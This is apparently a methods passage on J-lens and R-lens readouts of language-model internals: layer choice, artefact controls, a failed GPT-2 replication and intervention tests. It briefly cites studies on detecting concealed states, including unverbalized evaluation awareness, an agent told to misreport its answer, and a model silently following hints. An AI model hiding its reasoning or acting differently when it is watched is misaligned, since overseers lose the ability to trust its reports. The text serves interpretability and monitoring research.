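This evidence comes from one riddle. It shows that a lens with almost no output agreement can still recover an intermediate concept. Measuring how often this happens would require recovery scores for a set of labelled prompts at each distance.

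### When distance looks like depth

Huginn, which runs the same four layers 16 times, shows how misleading a single target can be. Wang and Reid gave it a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi and read it with four lenses, each with a different target. The lens can only read one or two repetitions before its target, so the answer seems to appear at a different time in each:

| Lens target | Steps at which "Tokyo" ranks first |
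|---|---|
| End of repetition 4 | 2–3 |
| End of repetition 8 | 7 |
| End of repetition 12 | 10–11 |
| Final output | 14–15 |

The answer is present in Huginn by step 3, but someone who had only the last lens would conclude that the model computes it near the end.

Uneven distances between activations and their targets can also create a false trend. When Wang and Reid used targets at every fourth repetition, some activations were one repetition from their target and others were four, and concepts seemed to accumulate with depth. They then fitted a lens for the end of every repetition, which kept the distance constant. The number of readable concept entries stayed between 31 and 44 across eleven consecutive repetitions, so the apparent accumulation came from the lenses.

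An ordinary J-lens is more prone to this problem because all its layers share one target, so going ten layers deeper always brings you ten layers closer to that target.

Wang and Reid's remedy is to compare layers at equal distances from their own targets. This is hard to do in an ordinary transformer because it requires intermediate targets that the model's output stage can decode. In Qwen3.6-27B, the logit lens gives the model's next word at no more than 9% of positions at any layer between 8 and 40, so a lens that targeted one of those layers would probably return few sensible words. Comparing two concepts, or two sets of prompts, at the same layer is more practical because the distance is the same for both.

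### Reading earlier layers with the R-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports noisy readouts for roughly the first third of a model, which poor fit may explain. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) tested this explanation with a modified lens in *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers*.

The R-lens uses the same forward pass and the same averaging as the J-lens, but changes how gradients travel backwards:

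- In the normalisation steps on the residual stream, it treats the number that divides the activation as a constant.
- In each MLP, the part of a layer that processes one position at a time, it treats the nonlinear factor of the activation function as a constant.
- Where an MLP multiplies two branches together, it gives each branch half the gradient.

Blank and colleagues designed these changes to stop errors from building up over many layers. The normalisation rule may also help with a weak point of the J-lens, which is that the readout multiplies a derivative by the entire activation. Doubling an activation doesn't change its normalised value, so the exact derivative in the activation's own direction is zero. With the divisor held constant, the result is the normalised activation itself:

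$$\frac{\partial\,\text{norm}(h)}{\partial h}\,h=0\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad\text{norm}(h)$$

On a single prompt, ignoring attention, the exact derivative therefore misses everything the next MLP adds, while the R-lens keeps it. Averaging over prompts blurs both results, so this can only be part of the explanation.

The R-lens's map is no longer a true derivative, so it should fail a finite-difference test even when the code is correct. The map at the target layer should still be the identity, and the model card *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* confirms that it is.

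The card covers matched pairs of lenses for eight models, from Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). Both lenses in a pair come from 25 prompts and target the second-to-last layer. Blank and colleagues measured how often each lens placed a labelled concept in its top ten at each layer, on five kinds of task. The R-lens did better on average, both over the first half of the layers and over all layers, and its lead grew with model size. The exceptions were the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the MLPs.

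Some examples suggest that the J-lens can show a step many layers too late. At the word "sushi" in a question about Japan's capital, the R-lens gives "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", the R-lens gives "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000. Blank and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell ten concepts apart, to estimate roughly how early the information is available. The R-lens came closer than the J-lens to the earliest layers at which the classifiers succeeded.

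The advantage may be smaller than it looks. Early layers probably need more text than later ones, so a J-lens fitted on 25 prompts may be weakest where this comparison matters most. Fitting it on 1,000 prompts would show how much of the gap remains. Some of the gap probably would remain, because the J-lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used that many and was still noisy in early layers.

The choice of R-lens settings is another concern. For two of the mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model card describes the released R-lens as the best-reading of several variants, so the largest reported gain is on a model whose R-lens had extra tuning. Tuning can't explain the gains on dense models, because they all use the same rules.

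It is also unclear whether "Japan" at layer 2 is a step in the calculation or just a word associated with "sushi". Blank and colleagues removed the concept's direction from the activations on 30 multi-step questions. On nearly all models, accuracy fell more when they removed the R-lens direction than when they removed the J-lens direction. But they did this at the second-to-last token of the prompt, so the result provides little evidence about what the model does with "Japan" at the word "sushi".

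Because of the R-lens, it is risky to treat an empty J-lens readout in the first third of a model as evidence that nothing is there. Claims about when a concept first appears should be checked with both lenses.

### Layer policies in use

The recovery score keeps a concept's best rank over all layers, so it shows whether the concept is readable at any layer but can't support a claim about a particular depth.

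A study can average its readouts over a fixed band of layers instead of all of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* averages its J-lens readouts over layers 24 to 58 of the 63 layers that the lens covers, or about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. The band comes from the range that Gurnee and colleagues identified in their own models, so the new study's labels did not influence the choice. Averaging can understate a concept that appears at only a few layers. If a concept is in the top ten at only four of these 35 layers, its average hit rate is 0.11, even if the lens reads it perfectly at those four.

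Reading one fixed depth avoids dilution but relies on that depth being suitable. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) use J-lens vectors for words of doubt and certainty to predict which of a model's answers are wrong. To avoid choosing a layer for each model or dataset, they read a single layer two-thirds of the way through each of three models (layers 40, 42 and 27). When they compared answers of similar length, the lens-based part of their score was higher for the wrong answer than for the right one in 66 to 68% of pairs. The two-thirds rule therefore found a usable layer in all three models, though not necessarily the best one.

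Choosing a layer in advance can also fail completely. In an early experiment for *Silent Dissent*, a coordinator told an AI agent which multiple-choice letter to report, whatever its own answer was. The researchers then read a layer they had chosen in advance, where the agent's own letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases. The layer may have been wrong, or the answer letter may have been the wrong thing to look for. If they hadn't tested the readout on cases where they knew the answer, they could have mistaken its failure for evidence that the agent had changed its mind.

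Their main study chose a band for each model by applying a rule to development facts, and registered it before collecting any test data. The facts were two-step questions, such as one about the capital of the country where a landmark stands, and the lens had to find the unstated country. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rule kept every layer except the last at which the right entity reached the top 100 at least 50 percentage points more often than an unrelated one. These are the bands for the four models, with layers counted from 0:

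| Model | Band | Position in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 74–97% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 83–87% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 78–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17–23 of 32 | 55–74% |

A single layer at two-thirds depth would fall inside only the Llama band. That depth may still be a reasonable choice for detecting doubt, but a depth that works for one kind of content may not work for another.

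The rule also had to change between models. On Qwen3.6-27B, the original version selected only layer 62, where the J-lens and the logit lens did equally well. The researchers wrote a second version that kept layers where the J-lens beat the logit lens by a set margin, and also used it for Llama. No Gemma layers met the second version, so they returned to the original for that model. They made each change on development data and recorded it.

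In agents that had given in to the majority, the J-lens found the original entity on the test facts more often than the control, by 0.85 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 in Gemma. The logit lens's margins over the control were between 0.00 and 0.06. Gemma provides the fairest comparison between the lenses, because the rule for choosing its layer band did not use the logit lens. The gap between 0.85 and 0.22 is weak evidence of a difference between the two Qwen models, because their layer bands come from different rules.

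### How much the choice changes a score

In their study of Mamba models, Wang and Reid report recovery scores both over all source layers and within the middle half of each model, where they also intervene. These are the scores for the residual-stream J-lens:

| Task | Mamba-2, all layers | Mamba-2, middle half | Pythia-2.8B, all layers | Pythia-2.8B, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.313 | 0.470 | 0.404 |
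| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.276 | 0.324 | 0.315 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.266 | 0.736 | 0.663 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.258 | 0.377 | 0.350 |

A band of layers can never score higher than the full set, because the score uses the best rank across the layers read, so the useful comparison is how far the score drops. On order of operations, the score drops by 42% for Mamba-2 and 10% for Pythia, so a much larger share of what the lens finds in Mamba-2 is readable only in layers near the beginning or the end.

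The choice of layers changes which model seems to do better. Mamba-2 beats Pythia on multi-step and multilingual questions over all layers, but does worse than Pythia on both within the middle half. Comparisons between lenses on the same model can be more stable. On Pythia, the J-lens beats the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six tasks, both over all layers and within the middle half.

Reading different numbers of layers in the models being compared causes a similar problem. Wang and Reid gave recurrent models a list of 80 words and counted how many earlier words the lens could still recover from the recurrent state in at least one layer. When they read only some layers, Mamba-1 seemed to retain 0.3 words and Mamba-2 3.1, which looked like an improvement from one generation to the next. When they read all 63 layers in both models, the counts were 7.5 and 6.7, and the apparent improvement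 disappeared.

### The best layer found afterwards

Choosing a layer after seeing the results inflates scores, by an amount that depends on how freely people choose. Suppose a lens ranks a vocabulary of $V$ words at random. The chance that a given word reaches the top $k$ at least once in $n$ independent readings is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{V}\right)^n$$

With 50,000 words and 31 layers, this gives a 6% chance of a top-100 hit, which the recovery score's chance level is based on. Searching 20 token positions as well gives 620 readings and raises the chance to 71%. Accepting any of several related words raises the chance further. These figures are upper limits because real layers resemble each other. In Ouro, for example, Wang and Reid found a cosine of 0.989 between the maps of neighbouring layers.

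Picking one layer for a whole set of prompts is less flexible than picking a layer for each prompt, but it still biases the pass rate upward. Suppose the true pass rate is 30% at all 31 layers, and each layer is scored on 100 prompts. The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, and the best of 31 independent scores is on average about two standard errors too high. The chosen layer's pass rate would therefore average about 39% on the prompts used to choose it and 30% on new prompts.

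The solution is to choose layers on development prompts and score them on different prompts, as with any other setting. *Silent Dissent* also separated the concepts, so that no intermediate entity appears in both sets. The development set should include cases where the concept is known to be present, so that the rule doesn't select layers the lens can't read. If no layer passes, reporting that is better than loosening the threshold until one does.

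The final result should include the score at every layer, with an interval for each score, the chosen band marked, and a control word's scores at the same layers. Because neighbouring maps are so similar, a real effect should usually extend over several layers, and a spike at a single layer is more likely to be luck. Showing the full curve also prevents a small exception from looking like a success. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the J-lens beat the logit lens at one of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. Reporting only that layer would suggest that the method works in this model, but the ranks were 220 and 221, and the J-lens lost at the other 22 layers.

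## Controls that separate the model's structure from artefacts of the fit

Even when the layers are chosen in advance, a lens can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model represents. It may return the same common words for every prompt, or one oversized coordinate may determine most of the readout. A control removes or scrambles one component while keeping the prompts, layers and scoring code the same. If the score stays about as high, it didn't depend on that component.

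### Removing the constant

The constant $b_\ell$ in a tuned lens can supply plausible words without any help from the activation. Two altered versions of the lens test for this, where $\bar h_\ell$ is the average activation at that layer:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{full lens:}\quad & A_\ell h + b_\ell\\
\text{no constant:}\quad & A_\ell h\\
\text{no input:}\quad & A_\ell \bar h_\ell + b_\ell
\end{aligned}$$

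If the version with no constant matches the logit lens, the trained matrix adds nothing. If the version with no input scores as well as the full lens, the score doesn't depend on the prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues used the no-constant test to show that the constant causes the tuned lens to differ from the logit lens in early layers. In the first third of the layers, the word vectors of the two lenses had a cosine of about 0.9, but their top words almost never matched. The cosine compares only the matrices, so it misses the effect of the constant. When the constant was removed, the KL divergence between the readouts fell almost to zero. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input at these layers. But the test shows only that its advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant, because the activation is still part of the sum. The no-input version of the test would show whether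 the activation affects the readout.

A J-lens has no $b_\ell$, but it can behave as if it had one. Its output splits into a part that is the same for every prompt and a part that varies:

$$J_\ell h = J_\ell \bar h_\ell + J_\ell (h-\bar h_\ell)$$

Subtracting the first part before the readout is the equivalent control. A J-lens can also lose most of its dependence on the input if a single component dominates its matrix. If $J_\ell$ is close to $\sigma\,u v^\top$, then $J_\ell h$ is close to $\sigma\,(v^\top h)\,u$, which points along $u$ or in the opposite direction. The final normalisation discards the length, so every prompt gets one of two word lists.

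Wang and Reid found such a component in the residual-stream lens for Mamba-2. It accounts for 86% of the matrix's squared norm at the earliest layers and 51% by layer 24. It matches the Jacobians of individual prompts only weakly, and Wang and Reid don't know where it comes from. The rest of the matrix can still matter, especially for activations with a small projection onto $v$. A quick check is to run the lens on a hundred unrelated prompts and count the distinct top words.

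### Comparing with an untrained model

One control is to fit a lens to an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights, using the same text, and repeat the analysis. Any structure that also appears in the untrained model is not evidence of learning.

In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, subtracting the residual stream's pass-through lowered the untrained model's cosine with the trained one from 0.509 to 0.008. To see why the raw cosine is so high, write the map as the identity plus whatever the layers contribute, $J=I+R$. For a test direction $v$,

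$$J^\top v = v + R^\top v$$

Both models' results contain the same $v$. Suppose that in each model the layers' contribution, $r=R^\top v$, is as long as $v$ and at right angles to it, and that the two contributions are also at right angles to each other. The layers of the two models then have nothing in common, but the cosine is

$$\frac{(v+r_1)\cdot(v+r_2)}{\|v+r_1\|\,\|v+r_2\|}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2}=\frac12$$

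Subtracting $v$ leaves $r_1$ and $r_2$, whose cosine is zero. Olmo's cosine of 0.008 is also effectively zero, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. The subtraction also made the trend across training checkpoints monotonic, while the raw cosine badly understated how much the map had changed.

The amount to subtract depends on how the code combines positions. If it sums over later positions, as the Olmo code does, the pass-through is exactly $v$. If it averages over all pairs of positions in a prompt of length $S$, the pass-through is only $2v/(S+1)$, and subtracting all of $v$ would create a new artefact.

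An untrained model also works as a control for word lists. If the model uses one matrix for both input and output, the lens tends to return the input token even without training, because the residual stream carries that token's vector through the layers. A claim that a lens finds words from the prompt therefore requires that it find them more often in the trained model than in the untrained one.

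Most lenses should easily pass a control that compares the trained model with an untrained one. This control can't reveal problems caused by preferences for common words or by extremely large coordinates, because both develop during training.

### Scrambling the coordinates

A lens can read an activation correctly only if each of its columns multiplies the coordinate it was fitted for. Shuffling the activation's coordinates before applying the lens breaks this match but keeps the same values. If the score doesn't drop after shuffling, it can't come from reading the activation correctly.

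Wang and Reid ran this control on a second lens for Mamba-2. They fitted it to the model's recurrent state instead of to the residual stream. They used one fixed shuffle and scored the result on the six recovery tasks:

| Task | State lens | Same lens, shuffled state | Share of score that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.557 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Multilingual | 0.615 | 0.056 | 9% |
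| Order of operations | 0.795 | 0.164 | 21% |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.049 | 49% |
| Association | 0.237 | 0.022 | 9% |
| Typo correction | 0.706 | 0.040 | 6% |

Almost the entire score on multi-step questions depends on the coordinates being in the right place, but only half of the poetry score does. The remaining lead of 0.052 on poetry may not be reliable, because with 98 poems and an average score of 0.101, the 95% interval around the state lens's score could be as wide as ±0.06. Calculating an interval for the difference on the same poems would show whether the lead is real.

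The poetry result also weakens the comparison between the older lenses. The logit lens scored 0.049 on Mamba-2's poems, the same as the shuffled state lens, and the tuned lens and the residual-stream J-lens scored lower. None of these scores is good evidence that a lens can read planned rhymes in this model.

The shuffled scores are a better baseline than a calculated chance score. If a lens ranked about 50,000 words at random at each of 63 independent layers, its expected score would be about 0.027. The shuffled lens scores close to that on multi-step questions, but six times that on order-of-operations problems. This is probably because the shuffled lens still favours certain words, and the intermediate results in arithmetic problems are small numbers, which are common tokens.

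Shuffling can also test whether a second source of information helps. Wang and Reid combined the two lenses by scaling each output vector to length 1 and adding them. On poetry, this raised the score from 0.029 for the residual stream alone to 0.114. But adding a shuffled state instead raised it to 0.092, so about three-quarters of the gain doesn't require a readable state. On multi-step questions, the real state raised the score from 0.475 to 0.679, while the shuffled one lowered it to 0.431. The evidence that the state adds information is therefore much stronger for multi-step questions than for poetry.

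If the activation has one enormous coordinate, a single random shuffle pairs it with an arbitrary column of the lens matrix, and the score depends heavily on which column that is. It is better to use several shuffles and report the range. Another control is to give the lens an unshuffled activation from the same position in a different prompt. This keeps the large coordinates in place and tests only whether the readout depends on the prompt.

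### Checking for word frequency

A lens that can't decode an activation may fill its list with common words, because they are a good guess when nothing else is known. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose that the model itself starts with such guesses and refines them as it takes in more context. They applied published tuned lenses to four models, including Pythia-6.9B. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top words were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, about 80% of these early choices had changed.

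But the lens could produce the same pattern even if the model makes no guess. Suppose the early activation contains nothing useful, so the tuned lens gives the model's average prediction at every position. If "the" has an average probability of 5% and every other word has less, then "the" is the lens's top word at 100% of positions.

Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for such a bias. They compared the probabilities that the lens and the final layer give to frequent tokens, and found them similar. This similarity can't rule out the problem, because in the example above the lens gives "the" exactly the right average probability.

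In their other, stronger check, they trained new tuned lenses with the most frequent token updated 1,000 times less often. This should have weakened any preference the lens had learned from the token's frequency, but the token still appeared as the top word very often in early layers. They conclude that the frequent words reflect the information in the early layers rather than a bias in the lens.

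That conclusion is plausible, but the early layers could produce common words in two ways. The activation may contain information that raises the probability of common words, or it may contain so little information that the lens outputs them by default. Retraining the lens can't separate these explanations because the activation stays the same. The no-input version can, because it applies the lens to the average activation. If that produces the same common words, they are the lens's default, and there is no reason to describe them as the model's guesses about a particular text.

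A fixed word list is a useful baseline for a J-lens, which has no training to modify. The list is the vocabulary sorted once by frequency, scored as if it were the lens's readout for every prompt. If the lens doesn't clearly outscore the list, the lens's score may come from word frequency alone. Claims about particular words should use control words of similar frequency. If the claim is about "bomb", the controls should be equally common nouns, because "bomb" appearing more often than "the" or "zygote" means little.

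### Removing massive coordinates

In some models, one coordinate of the residual stream is far larger than the others. Wang and Reid found that coordinate 2107 is 128 times the median size in the middle of Mamba-2, and that it accounts for an average of 85% of the activation's squared length across the middle half of the layers. One coordinate in Mamba-3 accounts for 94%. In Mamba-1 and Nemotron, the largest coordinates account for only about 20%, so each model needs its own check.

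The model itself relies on these coordinates. When Wang and Reid removed coordinate 2107 from the activations, Mamba-2's answer changed on all 37 questions it had answered correctly. The control therefore changes only the lens.

A massive coordinate can affect a lens through either a column or a row of its matrix:

$$(Jh)_i=\sum_j J_{ij}\,h_j \qquad\qquad v_w=J^\top u_w=\sum_i u_{w,i}\,J_{i,:}$$

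On the input side, a huge $h_j$ multiplies column $j$. If $h_j$ hardly changes between prompts, this adds nearly the same vector to every readout, much like a constant term. On the output side, row $i$ contributes to every word's vector. If that row is very large, all the word vectors contain a multiple of the same direction and become almost parallel.

Row 2107 of the Mamba-2 lens makes up 12–34% of the matrix's norm, depending on the layer. Setting it to zero changed the recovery scores as follows:

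| Task | Original lens | Row 2107 set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.443 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.335 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.417 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.304 |

The largest loss is 0.044, less than a tenth of the original score on that task, so most of what the lens recovers doesn't depend on this row. The row contributes something useful, which is a reason to report both versions rather than delete it by default. The poetry score rises by about half but remains below that of the shuffled state lens. This test covers only the row. Detecting a nearly constant contribution from the input requires a separate test that sets column 2107 to zero.

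Another experiment in the same study shows that the size of a lens's entries is a poor guide to their importance. Wang and Reid identified 16 output directions, out of 2,560, that the residual-stream lens and the state lens both use heavily. These directions account for 55% of the squared norm of one lens and 66% of the other. But when they restricted the combined readout to these directions, its score on multi-step questions fell from 0.679 to 0.233. When they removed the 16 directions instead, that score fell only to 0.643, and the typo score rose from 0.714 to 0.782.

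### The GPT-2 replication

The failed GPT-2 replication, a small study, ran into several of these artefacts. A self-described beginner, who used AI to write the code, fitted J-lenses on 30 sequences and compared them with the logit lens on 60 held-out prompts. One measure was the rank that each lens gave to the model's top next token. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's median stayed between 1 and 43.

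The other measure was how well each lens predicted the next five tokens from layer 9. The J-lens was worse at every distance, by about 8 to 9 nats.

To find out why the J-lens did worse than the logit lens, the author refitted it on 150 sequences, which changed almost nothing. The author then checked for an effect of token frequency. GPT-2's output stage adds a fixed bonus to each token's score regardless of the activation, and this bonus had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing the bonus worsened the median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A random order of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a median of about 25,000. The J-lens still did worse at every layer, so frequency doesn't explain the gap between the lenses, but a preference for common tokens does explain much of the logit lens's original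 rank of 43.

Counting the distinct tokens that a lens ranks first can be enough to show that it returns common tokens regardless of the prompt. Keeping only the largest 1% of its matrix's entries made the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, and the top five contained only generic filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to two of GPT-2's three known massive coordinates. The trimmed lens was returning common tokens whatever the prompt, which scores well when the correct answer is often a common token.

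Leaving the opening positions out of the fit improved the J-lens's typical median rank at early layers from 8,320 with none skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32. The first tokens can have unusually large activations, so their derivatives may distort the average. The J-lens still lost at every layer with all three settings, but its rank was improving up to 32, so 32 may not be the best setting.

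Yan and colleagues suggest fitting the lens only on the pairs of positions with the largest derivatives. They found that the derivatives are largest for a position's effect on itself and for a few specific positions in the text, and they treat the rest as noise. If the large derivatives in GPT-2 come from the opening tokens, this filter would keep the positions whose removal improved the replication's results. Anyone who tries it should check which positions it selects.

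The replication's next-token result is weak evidence against the J-lens, because a J-lens is expected to have poor output agreement. The future-token result is stronger evidence, because a J-lens is supposed to capture effects on later tokens and so should have some advantage there. The small fitting corpus probably doesn't explain the result, since the larger refit changed little on the main measure and about 10 sequences were enough on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

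Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that part of it comes from misplaced confidence. Spreading the probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token. The logit lens is unlikely to get below 3 nats on a word five tokens ahead, so a J-lens whose loss is at least 8 nats higher is doing worse than an even spread and must be giving high probabilities to the wrong words. One could correct for this by fitting a single temperature, which flattens or sharpens all the probabilities, on separate text. Comparing the ranks of the future tokens would also avoid the problem. If the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens on both measures, that would be strong evidence against it on GPT-2.

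The numbers provide little support for the author's suggestion that the J-lens gets worse with scale. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grows from 5.0 nats for the next token to 7.2 for the third, then stays about the same. Each of these gaps is smaller than the 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 small.

The study is good evidence that this J-lens predicts GPT-2's nearby output poorly. It is still unclear whether the lens finds intermediate concepts in GPT-2, and a recovery test would need questions simple enough for such a small model to answer.

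### Control tasks

Even if the lens passes every control so far, turning its word lists into a detector can introduce artefacts. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for a similar problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. They gave each word a random label and trained the probe to predict it. The model can't have represented these arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call a probe selective if it does well on the real task and badly on this control task. Popular probes on ELMo, an older language model, were not selective.

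Fitting a J-lens uses no labels, but choosing the words, layers and threshold for a detector built on it uses labelled examples. A control task for such a detector could give each question a random label, shared by all its rewordings, and repeat the whole selection process with those labels. If the new detector predicts the random labels on unseen rewordings of the same questions, it is recognising the questions and not a hidden state.

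Running only the finished detector on random labels would miss overfitting from the selection step, where most of the freedom to fit noise lies. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, for example, tests 22 readouts. If all 22 were useless and each had a 5% chance of looking significant, we would still expect about one to look significant. The 22 include a control list of words, a check that takes less work. If an unrelated list separates the cases as well as the intended one does, the meaning of the chosen words doesn't explain why the detector works.

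### Comparing with the text alone

An activation contains information about the prompt, so a lens can often detect something that anyone could detect by reading the prompt. The control is a classifier given only the text, trained and tested on the same examples as the lens.

The LessWrong commenter's preregistered test of a J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B includes this baseline. The model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint pointing to a wrong option, and the test measured whether the lens could be used to distinguish cases where the model followed the hint from cases where it resisted. The commenter discarded every example in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. They chose the list of words using two phrasings of the hint and tested it on three others, with 282 examples.

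The lens had an AUC of 0.746, where 0.5 is chance, and a classifier based on weighted word counts had 0.690. The lead of 0.056 was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the lens didn't pass. The lens may detect something that isn't visible in the text, but the word-count classifier achieved most of the same improvement over chance.

Another control in the same test used the same questions without hints but kept the labels from the hinted versions. With no hint to follow, the detector should have performed at chance. Its AUC was 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The interval excludes 0.5, although the commenter describes the result as chance. This could happen if the model follows hints more often on some kinds of question and the lens readout contains information about the kind of question. If so, the AUC of 0.746 should be compared with about 0.59 instead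 of 0.5.

The commenter also removed the model's written reasoning, which lowered the lens's AUC to 0.620. Removing a random stretch of text of matching length lowered it to 0.59. The lens therefore doesn't seem to depend on the reasoning in particular, which is encouraging. But both results are so close to the no-hint control that there may be little signal left.

Each of these controls has a result that should stop or narrow a claim:

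| Control | Artefact it detects | Failing result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the constant, or feed in the average activation | The lens gives its default words whatever the prompt | The average activation scores as well as the real one |
| Fit a lens to an untrained model | The architecture alone produces the structure | The untrained model gives a similar result after subtracting the pass-through |
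| Shuffle the activation's coordinates | The score doesn't depend on reading the activation correctly | A large share of the score survives, as on Mamba-2's poetry task |
| Score a fixed list of common words | The lens gets credit for favouring frequent words | The fixed list scores about as well as the lens |
| Zero the rows and columns of massive coordinates | One or two coordinates determine the readout | The score collapses, or a few filler words top every list |
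| Refit without the opening positions | Unusual early activations distort the average | The result changes greatly with the number skipped |
| Repeat the selection with arbitrary labels | The detector memorises its examples | It predicts the arbitrary labels better than chance |
| Train a classifier on the text alone | The prompt gives away the answer | The lens fails to beat it by the margin set in advance |

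## Testing the lens by intervening on the model

A readout can pass all of these controls and still show something the model never uses. Finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention. The researcher changes the activation along the lens's direction for a word, lets the model finish its run, and checks whether the output changes as the reading predicts.

### Why a readable direction may have no effect

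Later layers don't use everything an activation contains. Suppose two directions are always active together and later layers respond to only one of them. A readout along the other direction would be right every time, but removing that direction from the activation wouldn't change the model's output.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, used a simple classifier to find a direction like this. They gave models problems with proposed answers, some of which a quick check could rule out. In Llama-3.1-8B, one direction separated proposals that passed the check from those that failed, scoring 0.840 on held-out items, compared with about 0.47 with shuffled labels. Moving the activations along it left Llama's decisions essentially unchanged. The corresponding direction in Gemma-4-E4B separated the proposals less well, scoring 0.752, but moving the activations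 along it raised the share of proposals that Gemma accepted from 37% to 53%.

J-lens directions have an advantage in intervention tests because they are computed from derivatives, so small additions along them change the output on average. But these additions may only make the model more likely to say the direction's word. The derivative doesn't show that the model uses the direction to work out an answer on a particular prompt.

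### Removing a direction

The simplest edit is ablation, which removes the activation's component along the lens vector $v$ for a word:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its output distribution $p$.
2. Run it again and, at the chosen layers and positions, replace the activation $h$ with

$$h'=h-\frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\,v$$

3. Record the new distribution $p'$ and calculate the KL divergence between $p$ and $p'$.

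If the reading is right and the model uses this direction, the intervention should make the correct answer less likely on questions that depend on the concept. It should have little effect on answers to questions that don't, so a test needs both kinds.

Ablation sets the component to zero, which may be an unusual value. If the component is normally around 5 even on unrelated prompts, setting it to zero could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the concept. A useful second version of the test replaces the component with its average over other prompts.

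Belrose and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the tuned lens in 2023. They found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model. Directions that had a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's. This result supported the lens as a whole, but the test didn't check whether the direction for a particular word carries that word's meaning.

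### Exchanging two concepts

Ablation can damage an answer in many ways, so a worse answer is not very specific evidence. Swapping two concepts is a more specific test because it should produce a particular new answer. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model has to identify a spider before it can answer 8. If the representation of "spider" in its activations were replaced with that of "ant", the answer should change to 6.

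The edit puts the vectors for the source word $s$ and the target word $t$ into a matrix $V=[v_s\;v_t]$, measures how much of each the activation contains, and exchanges the two amounts:

$$c=V^+h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$, and $V^+$ is the pseudoinverse, which equals $(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ when the two vectors aren't parallel. Multiplying $h$ by $V^+$ gives the coefficients for the combination of $v_s$ and $v_t$ closest to $h$. Separate inner products wouldn't give these coefficients, because the "spider" and "ant" vectors aren't orthogonal and part of the spider component would be counted as ant. If $c=(3,\,0.5)$, the edited activation has 0.5 of the spider vector and 3 of the ant vector. The part of $h$ perpendicular to both vectors doesn't change.

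After this swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, picking each replacement at random from the same category. The answer for the new concept was the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A swap could also succeed because the vector for "spider" contains part of the vector for "8". To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swaps of the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

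Whether a swap works also depends on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model was continuing the text or answering a question about it. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Whether a swap works also depends on the layer. In *MicroLens*, swapping "undue" for "rural" in a request for an antonym gave "urban" only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens showed formatting tokens instead of the two words. From layer 21 onward, information about the word had already reached later positions, so editing its original position had no effect. For another pair, "comfortable" and "unfold", the lens first ranked "comfortable" in its top five at layer 23, which was too late for the edit to have an effect, so the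 swap failed at every layer. A failed swap at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

### Anthropic's comparison of three lenses

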